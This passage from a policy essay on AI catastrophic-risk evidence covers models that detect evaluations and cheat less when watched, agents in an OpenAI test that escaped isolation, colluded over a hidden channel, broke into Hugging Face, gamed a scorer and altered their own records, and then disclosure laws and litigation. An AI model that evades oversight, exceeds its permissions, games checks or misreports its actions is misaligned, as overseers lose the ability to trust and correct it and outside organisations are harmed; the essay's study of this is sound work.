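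*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies produced similar results. The simulation is stronger evidence than an invented scenario, because the researchers started from something a model had done to a real person and could vary the conditions. It doesn't show how often models behave this way in ordinary use.

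### Models that suspect a test

A platform can spoil an audit by detecting the researcher's fake accounts. Tests of language models have a similar problem even when the developer doesn't interfere, because a model can detect signs of a test and behave differently.

AISI raised the issue in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

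A model that considers whether it is in a test has not necessarily concluded that it is, or acted differently as a result. Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 come closer to measuring an effect. Its investigators used tools that interpret a model's internal activity, and judged that suspicion of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% for an earlier model, Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company offered little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, or even whether the behaviour became better or worse.

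A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added one sentence saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. Like a test with matched résumés, the experiment changed a single detail and compared the outcomes. It covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

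Suppose a model identifies 96 of 100 runs as likely tests and follows the rules in all 96. It breaks the rules in two of the other four. The evaluator would report a failure rate of 2%, but the rate might be about 50% in real work, where nothing suggests a test. The evaluator could report those four runs separately, but four are too few for a reliable estimate.

Suspicion can also make a model behave worse, since it may do things to people it thinks are simulated that it would avoid if it thought they were real. Someone defending the model could then dismiss a bad result as an artefact of the test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count unwanted behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. The July incident supports this recommendation, since Mythos 5 concluded that real people were simulated.

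The problem is harder to solve when a new model does well. Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model in both AISI's and Anthropic's investigations, and newer ones behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about whether better training explains this or the newer models recognised the test. Buolamwini could check IBM's repaired software on the same portraits and trust the improvement on those faces, because the software could not distinguish an audit from ordinary use. As models get better at recognising tests, good results will become less reassuring unless evaluators can show that models behave the same way when they suspect a test.

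### Agents that entered other organisations' systems

A real incident avoids the question of whether a model would behave the same way in reality. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models working as agents, which means they acted on their own over long periods. The agents got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the event a "warning shot".

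OpenAI shared about 1,300 transcripts with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined them for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they found about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages through an unauthorised channel, and about 700 of those agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents already had answers to the test questions. They spent most of their effort trying to make the scoring program treat those answers as legitimately obtained, and some altered records of their own actions.

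People's decisions also contributed to the incident. OpenAI ran the agents with fewer safeguards than its public products have and gave some of them far more computation for reasoning. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their channel came from those 198. OpenAI now lists persistence on seemingly impossible tasks among the causes.

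OpenAI's monitoring also failed. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data were affected. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. The cause differed from OpenAI's. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but somebody had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected, so the models did not have to break out to reach the internet.

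Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search of about 481 million transcripts, which found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That rate is very low, probably in part because most of the transcripts gave the model no opportunity to reach an outside system. In AISI's exercise, where the model had both internet access and a reason to use it, the rate was nine in 43. The gap between the two figures shows how much the rate depends on the circumstances, and neither figure is the rate at which agents do this in ordinary work.

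Whether these were near misses depends on the harm in question. Hugging Face had a real intruder, so for the company this was a documented harm with a known culprit. Relative to a catastrophe, it was a near miss at most, because the safeguards failed but no hospital or power grid went down and OpenAI stopped the agents. Sceptics can therefore no longer say that agents get past their controls only in the laboratory. METR had also found earlier examples, and its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention, 25 of which involved both deception and going beyond the agent's task.

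Near misses also led to quick changes. OpenAI tightened its isolation and monitoring of agents. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI suspended its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October, after adding real-time monitoring and stricter limits on internet access. These organisations had an obvious interest in preventing a repeat, and nobody had to convince them that the problem was real.

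OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at the week of 7 to 13 July, although by its own account the agents' unauthorised communication dated back to May. HireVue had similarly set the scope of the audit it commissioned. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies let independent investigators lead the inquiry after every serious incident.

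The European Commission has powers that METR lacks. Its AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were not enough, according to Euronews reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January and could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

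However, the EU's AI Act may not apply, because it exempts research and both companies' incidents happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this doubt in October. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. If the exemption covers them, the Commission will have little power over testing, when companies run their most capable models with the fewest safeguards.

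### From an incident to a catastrophe

The commentator Zvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, wrote that METR's findings were "exactly what has been predicted". He has a point, because people who worried about loss of control had long expected capable agents to evade restrictions and conceal it, and a theory gains support when its predictions come true.

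The same events also fit a less alarming explanation. Developers train agents by rewarding them for completing tasks, and agents sometimes learn to get the reward by cheating. OpenAI names this as a main cause. The agents were trying to pass a scoring program's checks, but OpenAI's version of the program did not check for the thing they were trying to fake. Nothing in the published accounts shows an attempt to escape human control permanently. This explanation is only partly reassuring, because an agent that breaks into another company to improve a test score could do serious damage in pursuit of an equally trivial goal.

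Several things have to happen together for such an incident to lead to a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a future model is capable of causing one, a 10% chance that it tries, and a 10% chance that the safeguards then fail. The chance of all three is 0.9%. The damage must also become catastrophic before anyone stops it. If the chance of that is one in 1,000, the total risk is about one in 110,000, and if it is one in ten, the total risk is about one in 1,100. Capability evaluations, demonstrations and near misses can improve the first three estimates, but they provide little evidence about the fourth, which in this example changes the total risk a hundredfold.

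Anthropic sets out a chain of this kind in its *Risk Report* (2026). The company makes eight main claims about the danger from models that act against their developers' intentions in high-stakes settings, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that its list of ways things could go wrong is sufficient. It acknowledges that the argument might fail if models recognise tests more often than it believes, or if their abilities change suddenly as they grow. A critic can dispute a particular claim in such an argument, which is more useful than exchanging overall probabilities of doom. But Anthropic is judging its own products, and no amount of testing can show that it has thought of every danger.

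Narayanan and Kapoor accept estimates of asteroid risk because there is a record of smaller impacts. AI incidents could eventually provide a similar record, if investigators noted how severe each one was and how many chances agents had to cause one. METR's 44 cases are a start, but they include only incidents that became known, and nobody has counted the chances. Even a complete record might mislead, because AI models keep changing, unlike the physics of asteroids. But it would still show whether incidents were becoming more common or more serious, and whether safeguards were stopping them earlier. AI companies hold most of the information needed to compile such a record.

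## Whether lawsuits, reporting duties and disclosure can transfer

Critics of biased software could sue companies for records they would not share, or persuade lawmakers to require disclosure. People worried about catastrophic AI risk can try both, but a lawsuit is much harder to start without a victim.

### Suing before a catastrophe, or after one

A plaintiff who asked a federal court for an injunction against an AI company over a future pandemic would have to show that the risk was imminent and substantial, under *TransUnion v. Ramirez*. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that lawyers and journalists could not sue over their fear that the government would intercept their calls, because the interception depended on a series of events that might not happen. An AI catastrophe would depend on a series at least as long. The plaintiff would also face the same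 danger as everyone else, and federal courts usually leave such widely shared complaints to legislatures.

A court can hear a case even when the probability of harm is low. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court let an environmental group challenge a rule on methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. By one estimate, the rule raised each person's lifetime risk of skin cancer by about one in 200,000. But the group had nearly half a million members, so the judges could infer that two to four of them would get cancer because of the rule. This calculation was possible because scientists knew how ozone loss leads to cancer, whereas nobody can calculate a comparable figure for AI.

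After a catastrophe, survivors could easily show an injury, but the company they sued might be unable to pay. US regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million. At that rate, a pandemic that killed a million people would be a loss of about $13 trillion, far more than any AI company could pay.

This also weakens the incentive to be careful. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected liability is only $5 billion. It would expect to lose money by spending $20 billion on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent far more expected harm than it cost.

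*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes making companies pay before a catastrophe happens. If a model caused a limited harm that could easily have been much worse, a court could add punitive damages for the larger risk. Weil would also require companies to carry insurance. These measures would make near misses expensive, but a jury would have to estimate the larger risk, and expert forecasters can't agree on how large it is.

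### Raine v. OpenAI

Lawsuits over harm AI may already be causing avoid most of these problems. They can also uncover how a company tests its models, which matters for catastrophic risk too.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they argue that ChatGPT was a defective product because it did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect.

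According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but the conversations continued. The parents also allege that OpenAI rushed safety testing to release the model before a Google product. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that Adam had a history of suicidal thoughts, that he had broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

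The conversations are good evidence of what ChatGPT wrote to a teenager in danger. It is harder to show whether they caused his death, because nobody can observe what he would have done without them. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate doesn't show how many of them ChatGPT harmed or helped.

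In February 2026 a San Francisco judge combined the case with 11 others in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). Five of the eight cases in the original request concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI supported combining the cases, and Adam's father opposed it. The judge paused all the cases until a single judge could take over, and barred new discovery motions in the meantime. The lawyers who asked for coordination expect to obtain terabytes of data and question many of OpenAI's staff. No reported ruling has yet decided whether ChatGPT was defective or caused any of the deaths.

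Eight state attorneys general have also sued OpenAI, on 14 October 2026, mainly for making unfounded claims that its products were safe (Bernard and Hendrix 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had sued in June, and Texas has sued over harmful advice and a chatbot it calls addictive to children (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). Some of the harms in these suits are physical, such as encouraging suicide or giving dangerous medical advice. But the eight states also cite OpenAI's own account of how its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

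State lawsuits over consumer deception are probably the most promising way for litigation to address catastrophic risk. The state has to show that the company's safety statements were misleading, but it doesn't have to show that a disaster is coming. State courts also set their own rules on standing. The drawback is that these suits may lead companies to publish less, unless the law requires disclosure. OpenAI itself published the account that the states are now using against it.

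### What tobacco companies wrote down

In the report that Governor Newsom commissioned, Bommasani and colleagues drew on the history of consumer products, including tobacco, to argue for disclosure rules. The history of nicotine shows how long a company can know something before the public does. In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, the top lawyer at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, wrote in an internal memo that nicotine was addictive. The US surgeon general publicly reached that conclusion 25 years later. In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, still told Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

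The memo became public that year because Merrell Williams, a paralegal who had worked for the company's law firm, had secretly copied thousands of pages of the company's documents. In 1998 a settlement with the state of Minnesota required the industry to release millions more.

AI companies may have nothing so damning in their files, since they can't have records of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. They may also not know about all their near misses, and a disclosure rule can't reveal the ones nobody has looked for. Anthropic found near misses it hadn't known about when it searched its old transcripts.

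Without such a rule, companies also have a reason not to look for flaws, because if lawsuits are the only threat, having no written record is safest. Casper and colleagues quote a legal website's advice that an engineer who emails a supervisor about a design flaw may later implicate the company in court. Ford lost a case of this kind, *Grimshaw v. Ford*, in 1981 over the fuel tank of its Pinto.

### Fifteen ways to produce evidence

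Casper and colleagues would require companies to keep written records and let outsiders check them. They distinguish substantive rules from process rules. In food regulation, for example, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. Their 15 proposed objectives are all process rules that don't depend on which risk turns out to be real.

Most of the objectives concern documents. Developers would register their most advanced models with the government, even ones they never released, and describe each model's intended uses. They would assess each model's risks, have an independent party do the same, and explain how they planned to reduce them. They would also record their security measures, computing power and shutdown procedures, and monitor a model's effects after release. Regulators would get the full documents, and the public would get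 redacted copies.

Other objectives make it harder to fill in these documents carelessly. Developers would have to report serious incidents, and the law would protect employees who report violations. Courts could compare a company's safety documents with its competitors', so a company that did much less than its peers would be easier to sue.

In February 2025, Casper and colleagues compared six countries and the European Union against 15 objectives. The EU fully met nine, and the United States met one, by having an AI safety institute. None of them had adopted the objective on comparing documents in court. Several American states have since passed laws that cover some of the objectives.

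### California's SB 53

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 but signed a narrower bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, in September 2025. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the approach as starting with structured transparency and building evidence for later regulation.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and imposes its main duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risk. With each new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and disclose how far outsiders took part in them. About every three months, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from models they use internally.

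The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It excludes risk from information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form, so the definition includes a simple version of marginal risk.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to McGuireWoods (2025). That maximum equals 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties.

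In its first big test, the law did not cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, and Wiener called that a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The reason is the law's definition of an incident. Three of its four categories require a death, an injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Some of OpenAI's agents did alter records of their actions, so a lawyer could argue that the fourth category applies, but the developer is the first to judge whether it does.

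This is a serious flaw in a law meant to produce evidence, because near misses are the best real-world evidence available and a law that mostly requires reports only after casualties will capture few of them. OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it a month after disclosing the attack (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

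### New York, the European Union and the White House

New York's version is the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. Once it takes effect on 1 January 2027, developers will have to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has passed a similar law, and *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares all three.

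The EU's AI Act covers more models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of such models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 turns this into deadlines for a first report:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
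- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment

The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will hire auditors before there are standards to audit against.

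| Rule | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum penalty | Public results by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | Companies' frameworks and model reports, but no state incident report |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | None, because the law is not yet in force |
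| EU, AI Act | 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No regular publication of incident reports |
| White House accord | Not part of the auditor commitments | None, because the accord is voluntary | None, because the auditors are not yet due |

All three legal deadlines start when the company learns of the incident, so a company that monitors its models badly has longer after an incident to report it. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, about a week after the attack peaked. If the attack had been reportable under all three rules, OpenAI would have had until 23 July in New York, 25 July under the EU code and 4 August in California.

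### Insiders and outside testers

Reuters learned about Amazon's biased recruiting tool from people who had worked on it. Employees of AI companies can also reveal dangers that no outsider would think to ask about, but they risk their jobs and sometimes their equity. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported for Vox that OpenAI had threatened departing staff with the loss of equity they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report.

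SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments narrowed the protection against retaliation, which now covers employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer without those duties who found falsified test results would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report suspected illegality. That law may not help if the conduct is dangerous but legal, and few laws yet restrict what AI companies may do.

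AI companies can suspend outside testers' accounts, much as Airbnb shut down the accounts of the bias auditors. Trying to make a model misbehave looks much like an attack and usually breaks the terms of service, even when a researcher does it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes two commitments for companies. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and disclose their findings responsibly. Under a technical safe harbour, it would promise not to close their accounts. An independent body, such as a university, would decide who qualifies, so that criminals couldn't gain protection by calling themselves researchers.

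Bommasani and colleagues recommended safe harbours for outside evaluators, but SB 53 does not create one. Casper and colleagues would only require companies to document whatever policy they have.

A safe harbour would help most with products that anyone can buy. It would not have let a researcher see the internal test in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. For unreleased models, outsiders need an invitation from the company or a regulator with the power to demand access.

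### Problems with relying on disclosure

New York City's hiring law showed that employers can satisfy a disclosure rule, or avoid it, without revealing much. SB 53 has a similar weakness. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, it sets no particular standards for what companies disclose and only requires them to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. Because a large developer must follow its own framework, a cautious lawyer might advise promising very little in it.

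In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to in its framework, including one for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Whether or not the group is right, it could make the complaint only because the framework was public. That is an improvement on Local Law 144, under which outsiders could not tell which employers were covered. But critics can more easily find breaches of specific promises, so California's law needs minimum standards to avoid rewarding vague ones.

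Auditors have a reason to please whoever hires them. Unusually good evidence of this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013) ran a randomised experiment there with the state regulator. For one group of factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less.

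The White House accord lets companies hire their own auditors. It would be fairly simple to assign auditors instead and pay them from a common fund. Repeating their measurements would be harder, because there is no numerical limit for the risk of losing control of a model, whereas inspectors in Gujarat could hold a factory to one.

Confidentiality is harder to fix. California exempts incident reports and companies' summaries of internal risks from its public records law, the kind of law ProPublica used in Florida to get COMPAS scores. A detailed account of how a model broke out of a test could help someone repeat it, which is a good reason for the exemption. But it also means nobody outside the government will be able to check the reports for mistakes, the way Barenstein checked ProPublica's data.

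California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must publish anonymised totals every year, beginning in January 2027. The portal described in its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* takes reports from companies and the public but gives no running count. So few companies are large enough to be covered that totals which protect their identities may reveal little about what caused the incidents. Researchers could make more use of a list of incidents that leaves out technical details but gives the severity and the safeguard that failed. What California publishes is one of its choices in carrying out the law, and Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that these choices will affect AI governance around the world.

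Developers usually object that such rules are too burdensome. Casper and colleagues reply that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already committed to risk assessments, the most demanding item on the list, and that the worst result of a badly set threshold is some unnecessary paperwork. They are probably right about the largest companies. OpenAI probably would not have asked for a stricter SB 53 if it found the existing one crippling, although a big company can also gain from rules that burden its smaller rivals more. California reduces that risk by exempting developers below the revenue threshold from writing a framework, though they still have to report incidents and publish basic facts about each new model.

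Following several sets of rules with different definitions and deadlines could be more burdensome than following any one of them. SB 53 lets California accept compliance with a federal reporting standard instead of its own if the federal standard is at least equivalent. Casper and colleagues also consider the worry that disclosure will lead to tougher regulation. They answer that if it does, it will be because the evidence persuaded lawmakers, which is what people who ask for evidence-based policy say they want.
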